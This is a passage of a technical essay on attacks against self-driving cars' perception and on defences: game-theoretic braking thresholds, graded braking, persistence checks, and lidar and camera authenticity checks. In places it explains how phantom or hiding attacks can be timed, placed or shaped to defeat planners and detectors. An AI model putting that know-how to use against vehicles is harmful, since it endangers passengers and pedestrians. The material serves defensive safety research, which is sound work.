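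The general condition uses the earth mover distance, the least change needed to turn one pattern of readings into another, as if moving soil between two piles. When the cost of changing readings behaves like an ordinary distance, the defender cannot reliably separate the two cases if

$$\text{EMD}(P_0, P_1) \le \Delta_0 + \Delta_1$$

$P_0$ and $P_1$ are the patterns for a bush and a person, and $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_1$ are how much the attacker can change each. In the example, the distance between the patterns is 0.5 and the attacker can change each by 0.25. Changing 10% of the frames with people and 40% of those with bushes would work equally well, because only the sum matters. An attacker who could change only 10% of each would leave the rates at 70% and 40%, which could still be told apart with enough frames.

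Tondi and colleagues assume that readings are independent and that the defender uses only how often each reading occurs. Successive frames from a moving car are not independent, so the percentages do not apply to them directly. The limit still matters because no braking threshold can recover information that an attacker has removed.

### Planning for the worst attack

The minimax rule chooses the threshold whose worst possible result is least bad. If attack costs are ignored in the worked example, hiding is the worst attack on both cars, with an expected loss of 100 for the cautious car and 600 for the strict one. Minimax therefore selects the cautious threshold.

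Minimax does not require the designer to know what attackers want or what their equipment costs. As long as the success rates and harms are right, no choice by the attacker can push the expected loss from one attack on the cautious car above 100. But minimax can accept extra false stops to guard against an unlikely attack. For example, it still chooses caution when hiding an object is possible but so costly that nobody would attempt it.

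The rule also needs some limit on the attacker. If an attacker could always hide a pedestrian completely, the loss would be 1,000 at every threshold, and the thresholds would all rank equally under minimax. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore limit how far the frequency of attacks can depart from the estimate, how many attacks can evade the detector, and how many additional false alarms the intruder can cause. They then compare detectors by their loss under the worst intruder within those limits. They acknowledge that the limits are not easy to estimate. For a car, estimating them would require testing how often the best available hiding attack succeeds.

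Another approach is to set the threshold where both attacks do equal harm, so that the attacker gains nothing by switching between them. In the worked example, no such threshold lies between the two settings, because hiding does more harm at both. Even if the car stopped for every phantom, phantom attacks would cause a loss of only 10, which hiding attacks would match by succeeding just 1% of the time. With penalties this unequal, equalising the losses means making the car even more cautious.

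### Choosing the threshold at random

A designer can also make the car less predictable. Suppose that it uses the strict threshold in a random fraction $x$ of encounters and the cautious one in the rest. The attacker knows $x$ but not which threshold the next car will use. The expected losses are then

$$\text{phantom: } 9 - 7x \qquad\qquad \text{hiding: } 100 + 500x$$

The attacker's net gain, after attack costs of 5 and 200, is the same for both attacks when $x$ is about 0.205. Just below that value, the attacker still prefers phantoms, and the public loss is about 7.6 instead of 9. Just above it, the attacker switches to hiding real objects, and the loss jumps to over 200.

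The best random threshold is therefore very close to the worst choice. At an $x$ of 0.2, the designer saves 1.4 per attack compared with constant caution, but only if the attacker loses more than about 197 by hiding. If there is even a 1% chance that the attacker loses somewhat less, the designer's expected loss is greater than under constant caution. The strict encounters would also include real pedestrians, and the car would fail to detect some of them even without an attack.

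Random choice works better when the two errors are about equally bad. Cárdenas and colleagues describe a network in which computers pass on one another's messages and a monitor reports those that don't. The monitor wrongly reports an honest computer half the time and catches a dishonest one three quarters of the time. If the operator trusts every report, they can be wrong up to half the time, the worst case being when all the computers are honest. If the operator randomly ignores one report in five, false alarms fall to 40% and misses rise from 25% to 40%. The error rate then cannot exceed 40%, however the dishonest computers behave.

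Laszka and colleagues report that earlier work by Viliam Lisý and others found that random thresholds may force attackers to use less efficient attacks. For a phantom, that could mean a brighter or longer-lasting image, which would cost more and be easier to notice. The car would have to keep the same threshold throughout an encounter. If it picked a new threshold for every frame, with an 80% chance of picking the cautious one, a two-frame phantom would have a 96% chance of facing the cautious threshold at least once.

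*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) studies thresholds that change over time as the possible damage changes. Such a threshold is easier to defend than one drawn at random, because a car might have good reason to be more cautious beside a school at three in the afternoon than on an empty motorway at night.

### Games written for vehicles

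Researchers have applied game theory to attacks on vehicles, but usually to decisions other than when to brake. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018) models an attacker who alters sensor readings to disturb the spacing between cars, while the car tries to keep a safe distance. In *Adversarial Online Learning with Variable Plays in the Pursuit-Evasion Game* (2021), the attacker chooses which sensor of a connected vehicle to compromise and the defender chooses which ones to monitor.

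*A Communication Security Game on Switched Systems for Autonomous Vehicle Platoons* (2021) comes closer to the braking problem. A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together by exchanging radio messages. An attacker can falsify the messages, and the defender can switch to a controller that relies on the vehicle's own sensors. In the example, an attack detector raises a false alarm 10% of the time and misses 30% of attacks. In the solution, the attacker attacks in about 83% of cases, and the defender switches to the sensors about 13% of the time when the detector has reported nothing. If the defender always trusted the detector when it reported nothing, missed attacks would be more valuable to the attacker.

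The attack rate in that example is very high, which makes an alarm informative. If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. Cárdenas and colleagues calculate that when one event in 100,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of normal events will be right about only one alarm in 1,000. A car that switched to a strict braking threshold at every alarm from such a detector would do so 999 times in ordinary traffic for every real attack, sometimes with a pedestrian ahead.

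### Attackers who only want to stop the car

The worked example assumes that the attacker values injuries as much as the public fears them. The people who put cones on robotaxis evidently wanted to stop the cars, not to hurt anyone. In *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002) say that hackers, too, are often motivated by curiosity, vandalism or peer approval. Their model therefore gives the hacker a fixed reward for breaking in, regardless of the damage.

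Suppose an attacker values each false stop at 50 and has no interest in causing a collision. After costs, a phantom attack is worth 40 against a cautious car and 5 against a strict one, so the attacker uses phantoms against both. The public loses 9 under the cautious threshold and 2 under the strict one. If all attackers were like this, the strict threshold would be better, setting aside the accidental misses it causes.

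But a small share of dangerous attackers can reverse the result. Let $s$ be the share of attackers who behave as in the original example and would hide a pedestrian if they gained from it. The loss per attacker is 9 under the cautious threshold and $600s + 2(1-s)$ under the strict one. The cautious threshold is better once $s$ exceeds 7/598, or about 1.2%, so a designer who believes that 98 out of 100 attackers are pranksters and protesters still has good reason to choose it.

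An attacker may also stop a car to do harm. In *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (2019), the attacker jams the sensors of driverless delivery vehicles to ambush them. The penalty of 10 for a false stop does not account for a robbery. If the stop leads to one, the penalty has to be higher, which weakens the case for cautious braking.

The attacker's motives also determine how much protection is enough. In the original example, phantom attacks are no longer worthwhile once their chance of success falls below 5/10, or 50%. Reducing that chance from 90% to 60% lowers the expected loss from 9 to 6, but reducing it further to 49% lowers the loss to zero because the attacker gives up. To deter the attacker who values a stop at 50, the chance of success would have to fall below 10%.

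Cavusoglu and colleagues found a similar critical point for intrusion detectors, which depends on how the hacker's reward from a break-in compares with the expected penalty if staff investigate. If the reward is 80% of that penalty, a detector that catches 90% of intrusions deters hackers, but one that catches 70% can lead to more hacking than having no detector. Staff who have a detector investigate less when it raises no alarm, and hackers exploit this. In a 2005 article, *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, the same researchers conclude that a detector's positive value comes from deterrence, not from better detection itself. A weak filter for phantoms could cause a similar problem if designers relied on it and relaxed other precautions.

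### When the cost of an attack is unknown

A designer cannot look up what a hiding attack costs. *Configuration of Detection Software* identifies this kind of gap as a limitation of game theory, which requires knowing what the opponent values. Decision theory requires only an estimate of how often fraud occurs, which is easier to obtain. The paper nevertheless found that firms facing strategic users had lower costs with game theory under most circumstances. Decision theory could do as well or better when both approaches led to similar settings and the firm and users moved at the same time.

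In the worked example, a rough estimate is enough to choose between the two thresholds. The table shows the public loss for different costs of hiding, with the cost of a phantom attack fixed at 5.

| Cost of a hiding attack | Loss with cautious threshold | Loss with strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 96 | 100 | 600 |
| 96 to 600 | 9 | 600 |
| Above 600 | 9 | 0 |

The designer only has to judge whether hiding costs more or less than 600. Wrongly choosing caution is a much smaller mistake than wrongly choosing strictness. Caution costs 9 per attack when hiding is too expensive for anyone, while strictness costs at least 500 more than caution would have when hiding is affordable.

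The costs of the two attacks may not be independent. *Who is in Control?* (2020) describes a radar attack in which one attacker first made a vehicle slow down for a nonexistent obstacle, then made a real stationary obstacle appear about four metres out of its lane. Yahia and colleagues likewise used one set of mirrors both to create phantoms and to hide a traffic cone. If a single device costing 50 could do both, the attacker in the worked example would hide pedestrians even from a cautious car, because a phantom attack would no longer cover its cost. The expected loss would be 100, far less than the 600 under the strict threshold.

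When the attacker's aims are uncertain too, a designer can assign a probability to each type of attacker. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) does this for a defender who switches between detector thresholds. The 1.2% calculation is a simple version of the same idea.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of a classifier, and study how an attacker could learn enough by testing it. An attacker can buy a production car and test how it reacts on private land, as researchers have done. Keeping the defender's rule secret may not help much anyway, because in Tondi and colleagues' model the best attack over a long series of readings does not depend on that rule.

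Dalvi and colleagues raise a different doubt about equilibrium strategies, which assume that the opponent also plays optimally. They consider this assumption highly unrealistic for spam. A careless attacker might use phantoms when hiding a real object would work better. This makes the attack harder to predict, but the minimax limit still holds because it applies whether the attacker chooses well or badly.

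### One threshold in many cars

Cars of the same model share software, so an attacker can reuse a working method on all of them. Suppose that once an attack has been developed, repeating it on further cars costs nothing. Against $n$ cautious cars, a phantom attack is then worth $9n - 5$ to the attacker and a hiding attack $100n - 200$. The attacker therefore prefers phantoms when there are one or two cars and hiding when there are three or more.

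A threshold that deters hiding attacks on a single car may therefore fail to deter them on a fleet. Caution is still better than strictness, with a loss of 100 per car instead of 600, but the loss is no longer 9. In practice, each further attack also takes time and carries a risk of being caught. Making attacks harder to repeat, for example by correcting the whole fleet's software soon after the first one, could restore the deterrent.

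Repetition also weakens a strict threshold against phantoms. If a phantom has a 20% chance of stopping each car and ten cars drive past, the chance that at least one of them stops is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

An attacker who wants to block a road needs only one car to stop in the right place. Assigning each car a random threshold does not prevent this, because a car with the cautious threshold will eventually arrive.

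Laszka and colleagues tested how much a defender loses by using one threshold for every computer, when some computers could cause more damage than others if an attacker took them over. In an example with three computers, the best single threshold led to losses at least 8% higher than separately chosen ones. In a model of a water network with 18 pressure sensors, the difference was at least 18%. The attacker always chose the targets that best combined high damage with a low risk of detection, so the defender could reduce losses by adjusting the protection of each target.

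The places where identical cars drive differ in that way, even though the cars do not. Hiding a pedestrian from a car is more dangerous on a busy shopping street than on a motorway, where a false stop may do more harm. Laszka and colleagues also prove that, with the best set of thresholds, every system belongs to at least one of the attacker's most profitable sets of targets. If a system did not, the defender could relax its threshold to reduce false alarms without making any attack more profitable. By the same reasoning, a designer could raise the braking threshold on roads where an attacker gains little by hiding a pedestrian, and keep it low where people cross.

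## Can a planner slow down by degrees or wait for more evidence?

The threshold calculations treat braking as a single yes-or-no decision, but a car receives new sensor data about ten times a second and can brake gently as well as hard. If a doubtful object is far enough away, the car can slow slightly while it waits for the next few frames. Taş and Stiller designed their planner to do this.

### Two plans with the same beginning

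Suppose the object list contains a stationary vehicle ahead with an existence probability of 20%. A conventional planner either stops for it or ignores it, and may keep switching if the detection flickers. Taş and Stiller compute a plan for each possibility and link the two:

1. Plan A ignores the object, and Plan B treats it as real.
2. Both plans must have the same first segment, which is the part the car will drive before the planner recalculates. They separate only afterwards.
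3. Each plan has a cost, $J_A$ or $J_B$, which rises with abrupt changes in acceleration and other discomforts. The planner looks for the combination with the lowest weighted total, $w_A J_A + w_B J_B$.
4. At every moment of the shared segment, the car must still be able to stop short of the object by braking fully.

The weights depend on the existence probability $p$ and the detector's error rates. If the detector makes no errors of its own, they reduce to $w_A = 1-p$ and $w_B = p$. In a simplified case where each plan's penalty grows with the square of the difference from its preferred deceleration, the best shared deceleration is $p$ times Plan B's. If Plan B calls for 3 m/s², the car brakes at 0.6 m/s² when $p$ is 20% and at 2.7 m/s² when $p$ is 90%.

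The braking requirement does not contain $p$ at all. If $s_{\text{stop}}$ is the point where full braking would bring the car to rest, and $o^-$ is the nearest position the object might occupy, the planner enforces

$$s_{\text{stop}} \le o^-$$

however unlikely the object is. A wrong estimate of $p$ therefore makes the ride less comfortable but does not by itself cause a collision, as long as the assumed braking and the object's position are right.

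The 2020 paper presents only this formulation, without simulations or driving trials. The method also needs a usable $p$, which many driving systems do not pass on. According to the 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, most models that predict how objects will move treat detections as simply present or absent.

### How long can the car wait?

Slack time is how long a vehicle can keep its speed before it must brake fully to stop short of an object. For a stationary object at distance $d$, a speed $v$, a braking delay $t_r$ and a full deceleration $a$,

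$$t_{\text{slack}} = \frac{1}{v}\left(d - v\,t_r - \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)$$

At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car travels about 4 metres before the brakes act and another 12 while braking, so it needs about 16 metres to stop. If an object is 40 metres away, the car has 24 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.7 seconds. If the object is 15 metres away, the car hits it at about 16 km/h even with immediate full braking.

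| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Slack at 15 m | Slack at 40 m | Slack at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 8.8 s |
| 50 km/h | 16 m | None | 1.7 s | 4.6 s |
| 80 km/h | 38 m | None | 0.1 s | 1.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 57 m | None | None | 0.8 s |

On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the 1.7 seconds shrink to 0.8.

Gentle braking gives the planner more time to wait for evidence. If the car at 50 km/h starts to slow at 2 m/s² as soon as it detects the object 40 metres away, it can wait about 3.2 seconds before it has to brake fully. If the object disappears after half a second of gentle braking, the car has slowed by only 1 m/s, compared with 4 m/s under full braking. If the driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds late, the gap then shrinks by 1.5 metres instead of 6.

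Waiting for more evidence does not always help a planner. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) observes that planning research typically handles all uncertainty conservatively, and proposes simulating whether resolving a particular uncertainty would improve the decision. If the car would drive on whether or not a faint object by the roadside is real, it has no reason to slow down for a better look.

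### Simulations of gradual braking

*Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Partially Observable Environments* (Taş, 2023), a later dissertation, tested a planner of this type in simulation. The car detected a vehicle 15 metres ahead, moving at 2 m/s, with an existence probability of 50%. In one run the vehicle vanished after 0.3 seconds, and in another it stayed on the list of detected objects with its existence unresolved. A conventional planner reacted more sharply to the vehicle than the new planner did. When the phantom persisted, both planners slowed to its speed, but the new one did so later.

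The dissertation also describes a real test drive in which another car approached a junction too fast to give way comfortably. The planner slowed the automated car slightly, kept a full stop available, and resumed speed once the other driver braked. The other car transmitted its position by radio, so the test involved doubt about the driver's intentions but not about whether the car was there.

Planning for several possibilities takes computing time, which reduces the slack. Taş reports that the planner in the phantom simulation needed up to 200 milliseconds on a 2020 desktop processor. A car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres in that time.

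*Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (Phiquepal and Toussaint, 2026) later extended the idea to more than two possibilities and reports the most detailed measurements, which come from simulation. Its plans share the first second and then split into one branch for each combination of objects that might be real. The paper compares this planner with one that treats every doubtful object as real and with an ideal planner that is given in advance which objects are real.

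| Simulated test | Every doubt treated as real | Weighted by probability | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, 20 pedestrians per km, 5% cross | 7.8 m/s | 10.7 m/s | 12.6 m/s |
| Average speed, 80 pedestrians per km, 25% cross | 2.9 m/s | 3.9 m/s | 4.2 m/s |
| Driving cost, 90% of obstacles false | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Driving cost, 75% of obstacles false | 1.79 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

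Unlike the pedestrian tests, where the doubt was only about whether people would cross, the obstacle tests include false detections. The car drove for 30 minutes past about 900 possible obstacles and could steer around them. The driving penalty combines acceleration with departures from the desired speed and path. Weighting by probability removed 65% of the penalty added by caution when 90% of the obstacles were false, and 74% when 75% were. The car still avoided every real obstacle.

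These gains depend on the doubt being resolved in time. In the simulation, detections became more reliable as the car approached, and at a certain distance every obstacle was either confirmed or disappeared. A reflection or a stray radar echo may disappear this way, but an attacker with a projector can keep a false pedestrian in view until the car has stopped.

An attacker could also exploit the branching by creating several faint phantoms at once. The planner needs $2^n$ branches for $n$ doubtful obstacles, so six obstacles require 64, which might force it to simplify its calculation or take longer over it. Phiquepal and Toussaint did not test this, though they found that a plan with only two branches brought most of the benefit in the pedestrian tests.

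### Phantoms that leave no time

An attacker can defeat a planner that waits for more evidence by placing the phantom so close that there is no time to wait before braking. At 50 km/h, that distance is about 16 metres or less. Full braking is then correct under Taş and Stiller's rule, whatever the probability that the object exists. The planner can't simply discount objects that appear suddenly at close range, because a child running out from behind a parked van would appear the same way.

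The painted vehicle that Shuvo and Hossain simulated works this way because the illusion begins only 6 to 10 metres from the car. They calculate that at 50 mph (80 km/h) the car has 0.18 seconds to react. It would need about 38 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking long before the picture started to look like a vehicle.

The other option is to show the phantom for longer than the slack lasts. A picture displayed for half a second, as in the billboard test on a Tesla, would force a car at 50 km/h into full braking only if the picture appeared within about 23 metres of the car, which is the 16 metres needed to stop plus the 7 the car covers while the picture is visible. A phantom that appeared 40 metres away would have to last at least 1.7 seconds to have the same effect, or 3.2 seconds if the car brakes gently in the meantime.

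Graded braking also makes the stop gentler when an attack succeeds. If the phantom appears 40 metres ahead and stays there, a car at 50 km/h can stop short of it by braking at a steady 2.7 m/s² instead of 8. That gives following drivers more time to react, but the car still stops, so an attacker can still trap a passenger or block the road.

Keeping a phantom visible can even make the system more confident that it is real. Trackers commonly raise an object's existence probability with each new detection, which makes sense when false detections are random noise. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) reproduced the mirror attack in a simulator with Autoware driving. With the mirror at 45 degrees, the tracker raised the phantom's existence probability to nearly 1, and the planner stopped in all ten runs, for a median of 0.88 seconds. In five further runs, a following car whose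 simulated driver took 1.75 seconds to react hit the stopped vehicle every time. With a $p$ of nearly 1, a planner that weighs its options by probability would behave much like one that treats every object as real.

### Waiting for several frames

A persistence check requires an object to appear in some number of frames before the planner reacts. It is simple to add and works well against brief errors. *LSRE* (2025) tested a learned hazard monitor on 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, in which every alarm was false. A filter that uses successive frames reduced the alarms from 8.29% of frames to 0.98%.

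Ganiuly and colleagues tried a persistence check against the errors that lidar attacks can produce. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. Most phantoms that had triggered braking were brief, and many would have disappeared before the third frame. An attacker who knows the rule can show the phantom for longer.

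Every frame of waiting also delays the response to a real pedestrian. At 60 km/h, a car travels 2 metres in 0.125 seconds and 7 metres in 0.42 seconds, which is roughly how long a projected sign had to be displayed for a Tesla to detect it reliably. At ten frames a second, the car travels another 1.7 metres during each added frame.

These distances matter most when a pedestrian appears just far enough away for the car to stop. If the system then waits for a time $t_w$ before braking, the car reaches the pedestrian at a speed of

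$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2\,a\,v\,t_w}$$

If a car braking at 8 m/s² from 60 km/h would just stop in time, waiting 125 milliseconds before braking makes it hit the obstacle at 21 km/h, and waiting 420 milliseconds makes it hit at 38 km/h. The first 125 milliseconds account for more than half of that higher speed. A check that seems short to an engineer can therefore be dangerous in an emergency.

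When there is slack, however, the same wait does not reduce safety. At 60 km/h the car needs about 22 metres to stop, so a 0.42-second check is harmless for anything more than 29 metres away. A sensible rule would require several frames for distant objects and fewer as the slack runs out. Uber's one-second suppression did the reverse, because it began only when hard braking was already needed. Close-range phantoms would still work against this rule, but it would filter out brief distant ones without delaying any emergency stop.

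A defence can also delay only suspicious data. The MirrorGuard filter holds back lidar points in directions where there may be a mirror while it checks them over several scans. In simulated attacks, the held points reached Autoware 0.73 seconds late. A car covers 4.1 metres in that time at 20 km/h and 6.1 metres at 30 km/h. On recordings of the real attack, MirrorGuard held back only about 5% of each scan. Bouferroum and colleagues found that without the hold, the share of phantom points removed by the filter fell only from 96.3% to 94.9%. That small gain may not justify the delay if some of the held points come from a real pedestrian.

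Waiting is no safer when the attacker is trying to hide something. *AdROD* (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign with patches designed to prevent detection. One version of its defence ran all the time, while the other started only after a tracked sign had been missing for a set number of frames. This delay used up more braking distance at high speeds, but both versions left a larger safety margin than having no defence.

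Ganiuly and colleagues also tested a rule that slowed the car whenever detections became unreliable. On the highway, when a real vehicle disappeared from the list, the rule reduced collisions from 27.3% of runs to 9.4% but increased travel time by 6.8%. When the rule was combined with the persistence check and a limit on sudden changes in braking, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9%. False emergency braking fell by 54.1%, less than with the persistence check alone. This trade-off is good if a collision is much worse than a false stop, but an attacker could slow the car just by making its detections flicker.

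### Learning when to ignore an object

Designers can train a network to handle doubtful objects instead of writing rules for them. Bühler and colleagues gave their network a bird's-eye-view map, called Soft BEV, that shows each object more strongly the higher the detector's confidence in it. A car with a score of 0.9 shows up clearly, and one with a score of 0.2 only faintly.

The network learned by imitation from 175,000 frames of driving by a rule-based autopilot that had access to the true positions of all objects. During training, the researchers added false objects near the car, usually with low confidence. Because the autopilot drove straight through them, the network learned that low-confidence objects often do not require braking.

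In the simulator, this planner drove as fast and as smoothly as a car with perfect information, averaging 4.2 m/s. Planners that braked for every object or used a confidence cut-off were slower. When the researchers shifted the confidence scores away from the values used in training, this planner kept its speed, while the one with the cut-off slowed from 4.0 to 3.9 m/s.

The safety results are less clear. The new planner collided in 5% of runs, as did the one with the cut-off, while the planner that braked for everything had no collisions. In another test, Bühler and colleagues replaced the artificial errors with those of a real detector on simulated lidar data. With a 32-beam lidar, the new planner collided in 5% of runs, compared with 10% for a planner that discarded every detection scoring below 0.5. With a 64-beam lidar, both collided in 5%. The differences are too small to show that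 one planner is safer.

The method relies on false objects being fainter than real ones on average, and the false objects in the main tests were also short-lived. The paper explicitly excludes cases where confidence no longer reflects the true chance of error. A well-made phantom that stays in place is one such case, and this network cannot tell it from a real car.

### Driving models without a threshold

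Many newer driving models plan a path directly from camera images. These end-to-end models have no single setting an engineer could adjust to trade missed detections against false alarms. Their caution comes from training data, which mostly shows ordinary driving.

Some end-to-end driving models do detect objects, but those detections do not determine how they drive. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated crashes of the models DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive. DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user before 95.9% of its crashes and SparseDrive before 95.8%, so a more sensitive detector would have prevented few of them.

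*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) measured how such models respond to a sudden obstacle. It digitally inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, where the vehicle would be between half a second and two seconds later. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed, so any change in the planned path was due to the object. An ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

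The six models tested reacted weakly. For four of them, seeing a pedestrian almost never led to avoiding a collision, and when they did collide, they had reduced the impact speed by less than 2 km/h on average. Alpamayo 1.5, which also writes out its reasoning, did best, but it still planned an unsafe path in 62% of cases with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead. Both Alpamayo models often identified the pedestrian as a hazard in their written reasoning but did not act on it.

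Such models would be hard to stop with a projected pedestrian, but only because they might not brake for a real one. Theodoridis and colleagues improved one of them, ReCogDrive, with a short period of extra training on edited scenes. It learned to brake hard, including for unfamiliar objects and in fully real scenes, and its ordinary driving hardly suffered. But the people in the training scenes had been edited in, so a model that learns to brake for them may also brake for a projection. The researchers did not test this.

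Some learned models also react to things that should not affect their driving. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned models in a simulator on pairs of routes that differed in one respect. In some pairs, the difference was a harmless addition, such as a crowd on the pavement or a printed picture beside the road. Most models drove on normally, but two, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, slowed by about 10% on average. PlanT also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way. PlanT receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so the mistake came from what it had learned about cones and roadworks. An attacker could exploit this with a real mailbox, much as Wan and colleagues stopped rule-based planners with cardboard boxes.

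The same models failed to stop for real obstacles that looked unfamiliar. When a wall blocked the road, usually one printed with a picture of a road, the four strongest models' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero. One of them, TransFuser++, had a lidar that could measure the wall. In another test, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns from their training instead of a general idea of free and blocked space.

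The same model can therefore brake too readily for a mailbox and not readily enough for a wall, so no single braking threshold describes it. Its designers can still measure its tolerance for false alarms and missed detections by testing it on paired scenes, with and without an object, and varying how visible or close the object is. To change either tolerance, they have to retrain the model and then test for both errors again.

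## Can a car tell a phantom from a real object?

Waiting for more frames filters out a brief phantom, but not one that stays in view or appears just in front of the car. An authenticity check, which tests whether a detected object is physically real, could help in both cases. It gives the planner new evidence instead of a different threshold, so in principle it can reduce both false stops and missed detections. Its practical benefit depends largely on how often it mistakes a real object for a fake one.

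### Four networks for one road sign

After fooling the Tesla, Nassi and colleagues built GhostBusters, a check that uses only the camera. An ordinary detector first finds a road sign, and the software cuts out the sign and its surroundings. Four small neural networks then examine one property each:

- **Context:** whether a sign belongs in that place. This network receives the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out.
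- **Surface:** whether the sign's face looks realistic. Bricks or leaves show through a projection.
- **Light:** whether the brightness is normal. A projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
- **Depth:** how the parts of the picture shift between frames as the car moves. Everything on a flat wall shifts together.

A fifth network combines the internal outputs of the four and classifies the sign as real or fake.

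The team filmed real signs on city streets at night and signs projected onto nine surfaces. It trained the system on 20,432 of these images and tested it on another 5,108. The context network had its own set of 20,658 road images.

Nassi and colleagues report that GhostBusters had a true positive rate of 0.994 at a false positive rate of zero in the test. A positive here is a phantom, so the system caught 99.4% of the phantoms and rejected no real signs. This reverses the usual meaning of the terms in braking, because a false positive here is a real object that the system calls fake, which becomes a missed detection if the car ignores it.

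A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6% of the phantoms at the same setting, so it missed four times as many. The four networks together did better than any smaller combination, although a version without the depth network still separated phantoms from real signs almost perfectly. At least two of the four disagreed on 90% of the images, which suggests that they rely on different clues. Adding GhostBusters to seven sign detectors cut the average success rate of phantom attacks from about 90% to less than 1%. The check takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign, so it hardly delays braking.

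The zero is weak evidence because the team set the threshold so that no real sign would fail. A test with no errors in $n$ independent cases still allows a true error rate of up to about $3/n$. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,700. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, and none tested the system on pedestrians. Context would be a weaker clue for pedestrians than for signs, because pedestrians can appear almost anywhere, but depth should be a stronger one, because a person is not flat.

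Nassi and colleagues also tried eight ways of altering images to deceive the networks, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of them. The combined system was more accurate than any single network, by more than 50% on average. A real attacker would have a harder task, because they could control the projected picture but not the wall behind it or the car's headlights.

### Objects that laser beams pass through

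A solid object blocks laser beams, so a lidar should record almost nothing directly behind a real car. A phantom made of a few false points blocks very little. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) introduced a check called CARLO that looks for this difference in two steps. It first computes

$$g = \frac{\text{points behind the detected box}}{\text{all points in the direction of the box}}$$

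If 90 of 120 points lie behind a supposed car, $g$ is 0.75, and the beams seem to have gone through it. CARLO accepts objects with a very low $g$ and rejects those with a very high one. For the rest, it divides the box into 25-centimetre cubes and counts how many cubes the laser beams have crossed. This second test is more reliable but takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, compared with 5 for the first.

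The researchers inserted fake vehicles 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car in recorded street scenes. CARLO, a check that rejects objects it classifies as fake, cut the attack's success rate from more than 95% to about 5.5% on average. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were fake, and the rest were real vehicles at least 40 metres away. The 99.5% figure depends on the test containing many fakes. On a road with hardly any phantoms, most of the objects CARLO rejected would be real vehicles.

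CARLO works poorly for pedestrians. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) found that CARLO's measurements for real and false pedestrians overlapped, because a person's box is small and contains few points. The paper's own check examines the empty region behind an object, called its 3D shadow. The shadow's length is calculated with the same formula as for a painted road picture, with the lidar in place of the camera. An object 1 metre tall and 8 metres from a lidar mounted at 1.8 metres should leave 10 metres of road without any points. The check searches this region for points up to 20 centimetres above the ground. Points in the middle of the shadow or just behind the object count most, since points near the edges may be noise.

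The check caught 94% of the false cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but it also flagged the shadows of 6.9% of real objects as suspicious. These errors usually occurred because a larger object stood behind the flagged one, and a second classifier can correct some of them. Hau and colleagues consider this case less dangerous because the check will accept the larger object. That helps only if the car stops far enough from the larger object to avoid hitting a person in front of it. When Hau and colleagues marked shadows by hand in 120 street scenes, they could assign one to only 41 of 45 pedestrians.

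Shadow-Catcher has a conservative range of 10 metres. Farther away, lidar points are so sparse that an attacker with 200 false points can imitate a real object's shadow. A car at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking before Shadow-Catcher could help. At lower speeds, Shadow-Catcher covers the phantoms that are too close for a planner to wait before reacting.

### Later tests of the lidar checks

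In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues rebuilt both checks and retested them. CARLO still worked close to the car, but for phantoms 30 metres away it was little better than guessing. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) likewise describes CARLO as a defence against basic attacks, particularly those close in front of the car.

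Shadow-Catcher did not reach its published accuracy. Its designers had tuned the settings on the test data, and the original test had used the exact positions of objects instead of a detector's estimates. Shadows computed from realistic bounding boxes were much noisier.

Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points in line with a real vehicle, at a different distance. The false object shared many features with the real one, and none of the defences they examined protected against this attack.

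Mirror phantoms cause a different problem, because the returning light is the lidar's own and has travelled a real path. In the newest evaluation, from November 2026, Bouferroum and colleagues tested several checks on lidar recordings from the real Kia in the mirror experiments. CARLO and a check based on consistency over time missed all 191 phantoms they were tested on, and Shadow-Catcher could not separate the phantoms from real vehicles. Autoware's detector scored phantoms as high as 0.705, about the median for real objects, so a threshold strict enough to reject every phantom would also have rejected about half of the real objects.

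Their own filter, MirrorGuard, looks for a large flat board and examines the points that appear behind it. An opaque board should hide everything on the other side, so those points must be reflections. They are also dim, because the light has hit the board twice. The recorded phantoms were 14 to 17% as bright as their background.

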